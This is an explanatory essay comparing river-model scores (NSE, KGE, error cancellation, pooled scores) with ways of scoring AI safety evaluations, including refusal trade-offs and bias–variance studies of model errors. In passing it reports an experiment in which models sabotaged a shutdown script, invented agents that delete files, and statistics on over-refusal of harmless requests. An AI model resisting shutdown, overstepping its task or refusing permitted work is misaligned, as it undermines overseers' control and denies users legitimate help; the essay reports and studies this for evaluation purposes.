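For a given correlation $r$, the highest possible NSE is $r^2$, which a model reaches only with no bias and with α equal to $r$. Correlation is always below 1 in practice, so the best score requires flow that varies less than the river's. A model with a correlation of 0.8 scores highest when its flow varies 80% as much as the river's. Matching the river's variability (α = 1) lowers its NSE by (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

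Imperfect timing is the reason. Some of the model's rises fall on the wrong days, and each adds error twice, once when the model predicts a flood that didn't happen and once when it misses the real one. Smaller rises reduce both errors. In the five-day example, stretching the simulated flow around its mean until it varies as much as the river lifts the simulated peak from 8 to 8.35, closer to the observed 10. But it also lifts the next day's simulated flow to 8.35, when the river had already fallen to 6. The total squared error rises from 10 to 10.7, and NSE drops from 0.75 to 0.73.

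So a modeller who tunes to NSE tends to get floods that are too low and droughts that are too wet. Gupta and colleagues point out that tuning to NSE leaves the peaks too low even though the score is very sensitive to errors there. This may surprise people who choose NSE because squaring the errors emphasises high flows.

Whether that matters depends on what the modeller wants to know. Averaging the observed flow over all days with the same simulated flow gives a line with slope $r$/α. The slope is exactly 1 when α = $r$, so a forecast of 10 is right on average. Averaging the simulated flow over all days with the same observed flow gives a slope of $r$α, which becomes $r^2$, so on average the model falls short when the river is unusually high. On the Pitten River in Austria, a model tuned to NSE had a slope of 0.96 for the first average and 0.77 for the second. NSE suits someone who issues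 daily forecasts in ordinary conditions. Someone who asks "If a flood occurs, can we forecast (simulate) it?", as Gupta and colleagues put it, has good reason to want a different metric.

### Forty-nine Austrian basins

A real model's stores and parameters limit what it can simulate, so calibration might not be able to adjust its variability freely. To test whether the problem appears in practice, Gupta and colleagues calibrated a simple model, similar to HBV, to 49 Austrian basins of 113 to 689 square kilometres. They tuned its six adjustable parameters twice in each basin, once to maximise NSE and once to maximise KGE. They used five years of daily data for calibration and the following three for evaluation.

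Tuned to NSE, the model had a median NSE of 0.76 in the calibration years and 0.59 in the evaluation years. Tuned to KGE, its median KGE fell from 0.86 to 0.72. Most studies, the researchers complained, report a drop like this and move on, and they asked "what hydrological meaning do these numbers have?" The components were more informative:

| Calibration years | Tuned to NSE | Tuned to KGE |
|---|---|---|
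| Basins with variability within 10% of ideal | 18% | 100% |
| Basins with total flow within 10% of ideal | 84% | 100% |
| Correlation | Almost the same | Almost the same |

Tuning to NSE gave an α close to $r$ across the basins, as expected from the algebra, and α reached its ideal value in only one of the 49. Tuning to KGE fixed the variability with almost no loss of correlation and only a slightly lower median NSE.

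In the evaluation years, the correlation fell by about the same amount under both methods. The models tuned to NSE still varied too little, while those tuned to KGE had the right variability on average, with more scatter from basin to basin. KGE's advantage on total flow mostly disappeared. The test covered only three years, which had about 5% less rain, so the result on variability is more solid than the one on total flow.

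In a few basins the two scores flatly contradicted each other. These are the figures for the Pitten River in the calibration years:

| | Tuned to NSE | Tuned to KGE | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, $r$ | 0.863 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Variability ratio, α | 0.899 | 1.004 | 1 |
| Bias ratio, β | 1.028 | 1.016 | 1 |
| KGE | 0.828 | 0.865 | 1 |
| NSE | 0.742 | 0.730 | 1 |

Every component improved, but NSE went down. Leaving out the tiny bias term, the NSE of the first simulation is 2 × 0.899 × 0.863 − 0.899² = 0.743, and that of the second is 2 × 1.004 × 0.866 − 1.004² = 0.731. Moving α towards 1 took it further from $r$, and the small gain in correlation didn't make up for that. The same thing happened on the Zaya and Glan rivers.

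Small parameter changes were enough to change the result. In 14 basins, none of the six parameters moved by more than 10% of its allowed range between the two calibrations. The model mainly released water from its stores a little faster, which made peaks higher and made flow fall more quickly after them.

### KGE and its weights

KGE came from treating the three components as separate goals. Each set of parameters gives a value for $r$, α and β, which one can plot as a point in three dimensions, with the ideal at (1, 1, 1). For some points, improving one component means worsening another. Gupta and colleagues suggested choosing the point with the shortest straight-line distance to the ideal, and KGE is one minus that distance. They also gave a version with weights:

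$$\text{KGE}_s = 1-\sqrt{[s_r(r-1)]^2+[s_\alpha(\alpha-1)]^2+[s_\beta(\beta-1)]^2}$$

With all three weights at 1, this is the ordinary KGE, the only version they tested. A simulation with a correlation of 0.9, 10% too little variability and 10% too much total flow has an ordinary KGE of 0.83. A reservoir manager who cares mainly about volume might set $s_\beta$ to 3, which would lower the score to 0.67. Equal weights are also a choice. They penalize a shortfall of 0.1 in correlation exactly as much as a 10% error in total flow, and there is no hydrological reason why the two should count equally.

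Gupta and colleagues wrote that their main purpose was to show that any calibration based on squared errors has systematic problems, and that KGE was "simply used for illustration purposes". They also listed its faults. Tuning to KGE still underestimates peaks, because both of the slopes described above come out at $r$ instead of 1, though this is milder than the $r^2$ that NSE gives for floods. KGE also measures timing crudely, because correlation combines the timing of peaks with the shape of the rises and falls. Errors can still cancel inside the combined score. They hoped that others would split the correlation further.

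### What a fitted model learns from each score

*Kling-Gupta linear regression* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) proves that the pattern seen in the 49 basins also holds for a simpler kind of model, which predicts flow as a weighted sum of inputs, such as the flow on the two previous days. Fitting such a model to NSE is the same as ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line. Fitting it to KGE gives the same line with its slope multiplied by 1/$r$. The two sets of predictions have the same mean and the same correlation with the river, and differ only in how much they vary.

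| | Fitted to NSE | Fitted to KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Variability ratio, α | $r$ | 1 |
| NSE | $r^2$ | $2r-1$ |
| KGE | $1-\sqrt{2}(1-r)$ | $r$ |
| NSE when $r$ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NSE when $r$ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| NSE when $r$ = 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.40 |

No fit can therefore maximize both NSE and KGE unless the correlation is perfect. The choice between them matters a great deal for a poor model but barely for a good one. With a correlation below 0.5, the model fitted to KGE does worse on squared error than always guessing the mean, even though its mean and variability are exactly right. In the extreme case, where the inputs have no linear relation to the river's flow, least squares predicts the mean, while the KGE fit produces swings as large as the river's that carry no information. This is a serious argument against using KGE for forecasts when the inputs are weak.

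Tyralis and Papacharalampous checked the theory on ten French catchments, fitting the models to 1999–2008 and testing them on 2009–2018. In the fitting years, the KGE fit had the higher KGE and the least-squares fit had the higher NSE in every catchment. The rankings changed only slightly in the test years. Their formulas also match the main patterns from Austria, including the similar correlations and the reduced variability. The proof does not cover real river models, which are not linear, but the nonlinear Austrian model behaved in much the same way.

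They describe the choice as "variance reduction" or "variance replication". Someone who needs the best single guess for tomorrow should prefer variance reduction. An engineer who simulates fifty years of flow to size a spillway needs floods as large as the real ones, and would prefer variance replication. Either way, they argue, the modeller should know which score people will use to judge the model before fitting it.

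Averaging NSE over many records changes the target again. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, proved that a model trained to maximise average NSE learns to predict a weighted mean of the possible outcomes, in which records that vary little count for more, rather than the ordinary mean. Suppose the same inputs could lead with equal probability to a quiet two-day record, with flows of 2 and 4, or to a stormy one, with flows of 10 and 30. The prediction for the second day that minimises squared error is 17, but the one that maximises average NSE is 4.3, because the quiet record has a hundred times the weight of the stormy one. Under conditions the paper sets out, the difference vanishes as the records get longer.

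### Splitting the errors of an AI system

An evaluator can apply the same algebra to any test with a target for each item. The two invented models from the previous section were both right on 92% of 1,000 prompts, of which 900 were harmful. If we code a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0, for the model's behaviour and the correct behaviour, the mean squared error equals the error rate, which is 0.08 for both models.

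| | Refuses all 900 harmful and 80 harmless prompts | Refuses 830 harmful and 10 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and shape part | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| Variability part | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Bias part | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Total | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Correlation, $r$ | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Variability ratio, α | 0.47 | 1.22 |

"Timing" here means refusing the right prompts. The model in the left column refuses too much and treats nearly every prompt alike, so its variability is low. The other model separates harmful from harmless prompts better, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.43. Its timing part is still larger, because that term also grows with the model's own variability, which is low in a model that almost always refuses. An evaluator should therefore read $r$ and α as well as the shares. For a simple refusal test, it is clearer still to count wrongly refused and wrongly answered prompts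 separately. The split is more useful when answers are graded on a scale by a judge who can be too harsh or too lenient.

This version leaves out the variation between a language model's repeated attempts at the same prompt, which a simple river model doesn't have. The closest AI counterpart to the hydrological split deals with exactly that. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing, as a system with an unintended goal would, or by behaving erratically. They separated the two with the bias–variance decomposition, an old tool from statistics:

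$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2+\text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The sums run over the test questions. Suppose a model fails a fraction $p$ of its attempts at one prompt in a pass-or-fail test. Its error is $p$, its squared bias is $p^2$ (the squared gap between its average result and a perfect one) and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model fails every time and near 1 if it rarely fails.

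"Bias" means something slightly different in the two fields. In hydrology it is the error in total flow, so days when the simulated flow is too high can offset days when it is too low. Here it is the consistent part of the error on each prompt, so a mistake on one prompt can't offset a mistake on another. The variance also has no counterpart in α, which compares the variability of a single simulation with that of the river. In both fields, splitting the error helps because its parts need different fixes.

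Two invented models show the difference. Both fail 20% of the time on a test with ten prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of failures | Always fails on two prompts, never on the other eight | Fails one attempt in five on every prompt |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

An evaluator who tries each prompt once can't tell these models apart. Each model will fail about two prompts, and each failure will look consistent because a single attempt has no variance. The formula would give Model B an error-incoherence of about 0.4 on average with two attempts per prompt, and about 0.77 with thirty. Hägele and colleagues made at least 30 attempts per question in nearly all their tests.

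### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 model. They used multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs checked by automatic tests (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On one of the disconnection questions, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

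Their clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had about the same accuracy as the shorter half but much higher error-incoherence. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases.

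As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 did not. In small models trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function, increasing the size reduced bias faster than variance, as if the models learned the goal before they learned to pursue it steadily.

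From this the researchers conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That conclusion goes well beyond what they tested. All the tests of bias needed a known right answer, and the researchers thought their tasks involved little error in the training objective itself. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, and many worries about alignment concern those cases.

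### A dispute over the measure

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, traced the claim about size largely to the formula. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the split based on log probabilities. When each attempt is a single letter, this version takes the model's most common answer as its typical behaviour, almost regardless of how often the model gives it. If that answer is right, the bias is zero and the whole error counts as variance.

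Graham and colleagues ran invented answers through the original code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000 for incoherence, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that guessed, spreading its answers evenly over three options, scored 0.940, which made it less incoherent than the model that was nearly always right. With this code, Model B in the table above would score about 1 instead of 0.8.

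A model that gets better at a test will therefore tend to look more incoherent. Using squared errors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a model fails 40% of its attempts at every prompt, its error-incoherence is 0.6. If an improved version fails only 10%, its error-incoherence rises to 0.9, although the variance has fallen from 0.24 to 0.09. In 2009, Gupta and colleagues gave a similar warning about shares of error. In all 49 Austrian basins, timing accounted for most of the error left after calibration, and they cautioned that another component's small share could mean either that it was nearly perfect or that the score gave it little weight. It is safer to report bias and variance as amounts, with the ratio as a supplement.

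Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same raw data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, both on GPQA and on the hardest fifth of MMLU. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models are more erratic on hard questions.

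The finding about reasoning length has held up better. Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, so the single-letter problem does not apply in the same way. Models were also less accurate on questions that led to long reasoning. If accuracy drove error-incoherence, as it seems to across model sizes, error-incoherence should have been lower on those questions, but it was higher.

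Variance can also come from the question. Graham and colleagues point to an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that was meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers found that most of this behaviour went away once the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The models had probably interpreted an ambiguous instruction differently on different attempts. A model with no preference between two options will also vary in its choice when forced to pick one. Hydrologists never had to separate this source of variance from model error, because a river gauge has no such ambiguity.

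To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers and asked each one 20 times. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the recent Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The models' answers averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and 71% to 94% of the questions got a single consistent position, depending on the model.

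Models that researchers had trained on narrow bad behaviour did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI and report how often they give misaligned answers. As with Models A and B, that rate can be the same for a model with a stable bad character and one that flips between characters.

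The test of the newer models measures only whether they contradict themselves, so a model that gave the same harmful answer all 20 times would get a perfect score. As Graham and colleagues acknowledge, developers have probably also trained their models to give particular answers to these questions. In addition, 20 attempts can miss rare behaviour. The results suggest that current models seldom contradict themselves on clear questions, but they don't show that the remaining errors are consistent or few.

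### What to do about a consistent or an erratic model

Model A always fails the same two prompts, so repeating the test is pointless once that pattern is clear. The developer should find out what the two prompts have in common, write more like them, and then change the training or, in the meantime, block such requests. The answer key is also worth checking, because a model marked as failing every time may be following a reasonable reading of the instructions that the evaluator didn't foresee. If both prompts involve, say, a chance to avoid oversight, consistent failure is what we would expect from a model with an unintended goal.

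Model B fails one time in five on every prompt, so no particular kind of prompt accounts for its failures. Taking the majority answer from several attempts helps. With five independent attempts, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time, while the same procedure leaves Model A failing on 20% of prompts. Hägele and colleagues saw a corresponding effect with o4-mini on GPQA. When they averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change.

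Voting works only if someone can compare the attempts before any of them takes effect. Hägele and colleagues note that this is usually impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. If Model B deletes files it shouldn't in one attempt out of five, it has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs of the same task. Model A would never do it on eight of the ten tasks but would always do it on the other two, so an attacker who finds one of those two can rely on it every time.

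## Errors that cancel in a combined score

Splitting a score into components helps only if each component can be trusted. KGE's bias ratio compares total simulated flow with total observed flow, so a model that simulates too little water in one flood and too much in the next can have an almost perfect ratio. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues showed in *When best is the enemy of good* (2023) that KGE can therefore rank a simulation with two errors above one with a single error.

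### How a second mistake raises the score

They built an artificial record of two identical floods and compared two simulations of it. Both make the first flood 25% too small. One then makes the second flood 20% too large, while the other gets it exactly right. The simulation with two errors is never closer to the river than the other one, and for the whole second flood it is further away. The published components nevertheless favour it:

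| | Second flood 20% too large | Second flood exact | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, $r$ | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Variability ratio, α | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Bias ratio, β | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1 |

Putting these into the KGE formula gives:

$$\text{KGE}_{\text{two errors}} = 1-\sqrt{0.04^2+0.01^2+0.02^2} = 0.95$$

$$\text{KGE}_{\text{one error}} = 1-\sqrt{0.01^2+0.11^2+0.12^2} = 0.84$$

Suppose each real flood carries 100 units of water. The simulation with one error carries 75 + 100 = 175 units, or 88% of the true total. The one with two errors carries 75 + 120 = 195 units, or 98%. The formula compares total volumes, so a surplus in one flood offsets a shortage in the other. The variability ratio also improves, because the oversized flood restores some of the spread that the undersized one removed. Only the correlation gets worse, falling by just 0.03.

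Squared errors can't cancel like this. For two identical floods, the squared error is proportional to 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.1025 with both mistakes and to 0.25² = 0.0625 with one. The second mistake makes the squared error 64% larger, so NSE correctly gives a higher score to the simulation with one mistake.

NSE splits into nearly the same three parts as KGE, and its bias part also improves with the second mistake. But the parts of NSE add up exactly to the squared error, so the other parts lose more than the bias part gains. KGE weights the parts differently, which removes that guarantee. Reporting the components, as Gupta and colleagues advise, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a bias ratio of 0.98 can come from a model that is accurate throughout or from one with large errors in both directions.

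### Testing nine scores

Cinkus and colleagues then varied the size of both floods, multiplying the true flow in each by 361 factors from about 0.44 to 2.29. They tried every pair of factors and scored the resulting 130,321 simulations with nine criteria. A good criterion should give its best score to the simulation that matches the second flood exactly, whatever the error in the first.

Only two of the nine scores always did so, NSE and the modified index of agreement, $d_1$, which uses absolute errors. KGE and six related scores always rated at least one simulation with two wrong floods higher, unless the first flood was already exact. The simulation they rated highest always had errors in opposite directions. The Liu mean efficiency, a KGE variant meant to improve the simulation of extremes, did worst, giving a perfect 1 to many simulations that got both floods wrong.

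The modified KGE replaces α with α/β so that the variability term no longer depends on the total amount of water. In the two-flood example, this reduces the unfair advantage from 0.12 to 0.06.

In *Introducing the Model Fidelity Metric*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a real flow record from an American river, joined to a copy of itself. They tried 50 sizes of error, from 100% down to 2%. KGE scored the simulation with two errors higher every time, and the modified KGE ranked the simulations correctly only for the two largest error sizes. NSE ranked them correctly in all 50 cases.

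In both experiments, the researchers could set the errors freely. The results show that the scores improve when errors cancel, but not how often a real model, with its limited set of parameters, can produce errors that do.

### The Unica springs

Cinkus and colleagues compared two models of the Unica springs in Slovenia, which drain about 820 square kilometres of limestone. One was a neural network and the other a conventional model with three stores. In the test year, 2017, the network slightly underestimated several floods, while the store model greatly overestimated some floods and missed some small ones.

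| | Neural network | Store model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, $r$ | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Variability ratio, α | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Bias ratio, β | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| KGE, from these components | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| NSE, from its own components | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The store model scores much higher than the network on KGE, although its absolute errors over the year add up to 16% more. Its bias ratio is perfect because its overestimates and underestimates happen to cancel.

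The case is weaker evidence than the floods, partly because the researchers deliberately picked a store simulation with a lot of cancellation. They also admit that their preference for the network rests on expert judgement. The network's flow varies 22% too little, and a hydrologist who needs realistic extremes might reasonably hold that against it. Even with a perfect bias ratio of 1, its KGE would rise only to 0.77, so most of the gap comes from variability.

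Cinkus and colleagues advise modellers to use scores that resist cancellation, such as $d_1$, or are less affected by it, such as the modified KGE. NSE is immune to cancellation but tends to flatten floods, as described in the previous section. They also suggest using several criteria and increasing KGE's weight on correlation, the component that cancellation improves least. At Unica, the network gets the higher KGE only once the weight on correlation reaches 4, with each of the other components weighted at 1. Reweighting helps only if the modeller chooses the weights before seeing the result, since some set of weights can justify almost any preference.

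### Refusals that cancel

An AI evaluator meets the same arithmetic when a test mixes harmful and harmless requests. Take two invented models and 100 requests of each kind:

| | Model C | Model D | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total refusal rate | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Requests handled correctly | 80% | 90% | 100% |

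Model C has exactly the ideal refusal rate because its 20 unnecessary refusals offset the 20 harmful requests it answered. Model D does equally well on harmful requests and better on harmless ones, so there is no reason to prefer Model C, even though Model D's lower refusal rate makes it seem too permissive.

The parallel is limited because KGE gets this case right. If we code refusals as 1 and answers as 0, KGE is 0.60 for Model C and 0.73 for Model D. Each mistake here turns a whole answer into its opposite, and the correlation drops from 0.82 to 0.60, much more than in the flood example. The danger for AI evaluation is therefore mainly in totals and averages that nobody has checked against individual items. For instance, a judge that is too harsh on half the transcripts and too lenient on the other half can have the same average grade as a human panel, so evaluators should check the judge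 by comparing grades transcript by transcript.

Published figures sometimes combine refusals of harmful and harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That is a useful upper limit on how many sessions they interrupt, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests they miss. Anthropic reported the two kinds of refusal separately in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5. On cyber-related coding tests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, whereas a total refusal rate would have shown only that refusals went up.

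### Do the two errors trade off?

If models that refused more harmless requests always answered fewer harmful ones, evaluators could measure one rate and infer the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both for 21 models with downloadable weights. On OR-Bench, a test made largely of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the extremes were far apart:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
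|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Llama and DeepSeek were consistent with a trade-off between the two rates, but Airavata did badly on both and Qwen did well on both. Across all the models, the correlation between the rates was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that safety is two-dimensional and that any single-number summary loses essential information.

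Other studies find a trade-off. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models in *aiXamine* and found that those better at resisting jailbreaks tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.39. Desai and colleagues found a stronger link between rankings on the two kinds of test. Al Hasan and Biswas tested only 21 models, so a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction would be consistent with their result, and the studies conflict less than they seem to. None of them finds a link strong enough for evaluators to skip either measurement.

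### Four rules for combining dimensions

Errors can offset one another when an evaluator combines scores for several dimensions of behaviour, even after measuring each one separately. The new hydrological score that Wu and colleagues propose, for example, resists cancellation between floods but combines three components by their distance from the ideal, as KGE does. In one test, the simulated flow rose whenever the real flow fell, but the simulation still scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 because its variability and distribution of flows were perfect.

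How much a strong dimension can make up for a weak one depends on the rule:

- **Arithmetic mean:** a point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else.
- **Geometric mean:** the evaluator multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root. Halving one score then cancels out doubling another, and a zero anywhere makes the result zero.
- **Worst dimension:** the lowest score is the result, and the others don't count.
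- **Pass/fail conditions:** a model that misses a minimum is out, and the evaluator ranks only the rest.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with four signals, three at 0.9 and one at zero. The arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, but the geometric mean is close to zero. The paper uses the geometric mean rather than the lowest signal alone, because one badly calibrated signal could then determine the whole score.

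Applied to real scores, the four rules can produce three different winners. Deniz and colleagues rate models from 0 to 100 on nine services. The table below applies the rules to their scores on three of those services for four models, chosen because they have different weak points. The minimum of 60 in the last row is arbitrary.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
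| Resisting jailbreaks | 51.4 | 70.3 | 99.5 | 70.5 |
| Protecting private data | 91.1 | 65.1 | 48.4 | 80.8 |
| Answering harmless requests | 94.4 | 94.4 | 79.6 | 67.2 |
| Arithmetic mean | **79.0** | 76.6 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| Geometric mean | **76.2** | 75.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Worst dimension | 51.4 | 65.1 | 48.4 | **67.2** |
| Mean, if every score is at least 60 | Out | **76.6** | Out | 72.8 |

Claude 3.5 ranks last by the arithmetic mean but first when models are ranked by their lowest dimension score. Gemini 3 wins under the pass/fail rule, but its privacy score would disqualify it if the minimum were 66 instead of 60.

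The worst-dimension rule also assumes that a score of 65 means the same on every test, which is doubtful. The 20 models with the highest overall scores get 82 to 92 on unusual writing styles but 62 to 77 on adversarially altered text. A model's lowest score may therefore reflect the hardest test rather than its most serious fault. Measuring each dimension against its own baseline would reduce this problem.

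Deniz and colleagues' overall score is the arithmetic mean of the scores for all nine services, and it hides losses. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose by 3.8 points while the privacy score fell by 21.7. Divided by nine, that fall lowered the overall score by only 2.4 points, and gains elsewhere more than offset it.

Researchers often use the harmonic mean to balance safety against usefulness, because it penalises a low score even more than the geometric mean does. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) first converts the over-refusal rate into the share of harmless requests answered, so that higher is better on both dimensions. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports both refusal rates, then combines them into an F1 score with refusing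 a harmful request as the positive class. As on R-Judge, a model that always gives the same answer can still get a high F1. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 0.67, while the harmonic mean of its two success rates (100% and 0%) is zero.

### Conditions that a good score can't buy off

Some failures are so serious that no amount of usefulness should make up for them. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI systems that advise industrial plant operators. A system might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommend a step it has no authority to take. In a weighted average, the correct diagnosis would partly offset the unauthorized recommendation.

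Misra and colleagues first put each recommendation through five checks: whether the record is complete, the evidence valid, the hazard understood, the action permitted and the physical consequences acceptable. A recommendation that fails any check gets no overall score, rather than a zero, so that it stays out of the ranking. Misra and colleagues give the rest a weighted score, which they call a secondary summary, and want evaluators to publish the result of every check beside it. They also count holding back, verifying or passing the decision to a person as correct when the evidence is poor or authority is lacking, so that a system doesn't fail just for being cautious.

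So far this is a design with two example plants, both written by the same team, and it provides no evidence yet that such checks predict safe operation. Pass/fail conditions also need measurements that are accurate near the limit. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI judges grade the same answers. Across models, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful-answer rates had a correlation of only 0.36. On ToxiGen, a test built from hate speech, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful, and the other rated 1.12% harmful. A rule that allowed at most 0.5% would pass or fail the model depending on the judge.

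### When one number is enough

Anyone choosing a model must eventually rank the options, and a list of scores doesn't do that unless one model is best on everything. The lists may not be comparable either, since *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of the field, found no multidimensional safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently across leading models. A developer can also draw attention to whichever dimension improved, which is harder with a single score fixed in advance.

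The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compared ways of prompting a model by combining a moral judgement score with a safety score, using the harmonic, weighted harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means. The top three prompting methods were the same with each mean, and no method moved more than one place from its rank under the ordinary harmonic mean. Claude 4.5, which is also in Deniz and colleagues' set, would rank first among their top 20 under all four rules in the table above.

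The choice of weights can matter more. Deniz and colleagues reranked their top 15 models under six sets of priorities, such as those of a hospital or a coding tool. They found that 27% of model pairs changed order between sets of priorities, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places. When they drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, broad groups of stronger and weaker models stayed fairly stable, but the order within each group didn't. A single score can therefore be good enough to narrow a long list but a poor way to choose among the models that remain.

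A combined score is easiest to defend when its weights reflect an agreed judgment of how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose Model D answers 20 harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones, while a stricter model answers only 5 harmful requests but refuses 30 harmless ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, Model D is better, with 20 mistakes to the stricter model's 35. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, Model D's weighted total is 200 and the stricter model's is 80, so the stricter model is better. The two tie when a harmful answer is exactly twice as bad. Anthropic made a choice of this kind for Claude Fable 5.1, when it accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses in return for a wider safety margin against cyber misuse. If a developer publishes both counts and its weights, a customer with different priorities can redo the calculation.

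## Pooling scores across rivers, periods and test sets

Evaluators pool results from different periods, rivers or test sets as well as from different dimensions of behaviour. A pooled NSE can fall outside the range of the scores of its parts, which most people would not expect. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) describes a hydrologist whose model scores 0.77 over one period and 0.75 over the next, which includes a large flood. Over both periods together, the model scores 0.80.

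### Why the whole can beat both parts

NSE's constant guess, the mean flow, depends on which days the hydrologist includes. If the record covers only a flood, the guess is the flood's own average. If it also covers a quiet spell, the average is too low for the flood and too high for the quiet days. The model's errors stay the same while the errors of the constant guess grow.

The model had an NSE of 0.75 on the invented five-day flood used earlier. Suppose five quiet days follow, with flows of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 2, and the model simulates them as 1, 2, 2.5, 2 and 2.5.

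| Days scored | Mean flow | Squared error of the model | Squared error of guessing the mean | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 5 | 10 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Quiet spell | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both | 3.5 | 10.5 | 64.5 | 0.84 |

The two separate guesses have squared errors totalling 42, while the single guess of 3.5 has 64.5. The extra 22.5 comes entirely from the gap between the two means. If we call it $B$, and write $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the squared errors of the separate guesses, the pooled score is:

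$$\text{NSE}_{\text{both}} = \frac{D_1\,\text{NSE}_1+D_2\,\text{NSE}_2+B}{D_1+D_2+B}$$

This is a weighted average of the model's NSE on each part and a perfect score of 1, which has the weight $B$. Here it is (30 + 1.5 + 22.5)/64.5 = 0.84. The pooled NSE can therefore never be lower than the lowest NSE among the parts, as Klotz and colleagues prove in general. Its only upper limit is 1, because the perfect score gets more weight the further apart the means are.

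The higher score is valid, because a model that simulates more water in the flood than in the quiet spell captures a difference that guessing 3.5 every day misses. Each part's own NSE doesn't reflect this advantage, so the NSEs of the parts alone aren't enough to calculate the overall NSE.

To see how large the effect could be, Klotz and colleagues divided the days in an American stream's flow record into low and high flows. They built artificial simulations by adding noise to the observed flow and adjusting the result until each part had a chosen NSE. The NSE for low flows was always 0.5, while the NSE for high flows and the share of days counted as low each varied from 0.1 to 0.9.

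The overall NSE was often higher than the NSE of either part and never lower than both. It exceeded them most when the two parts had equal scores and 90% of the days counted as low, which left a few very high flows whose mean was far from that of the rest.

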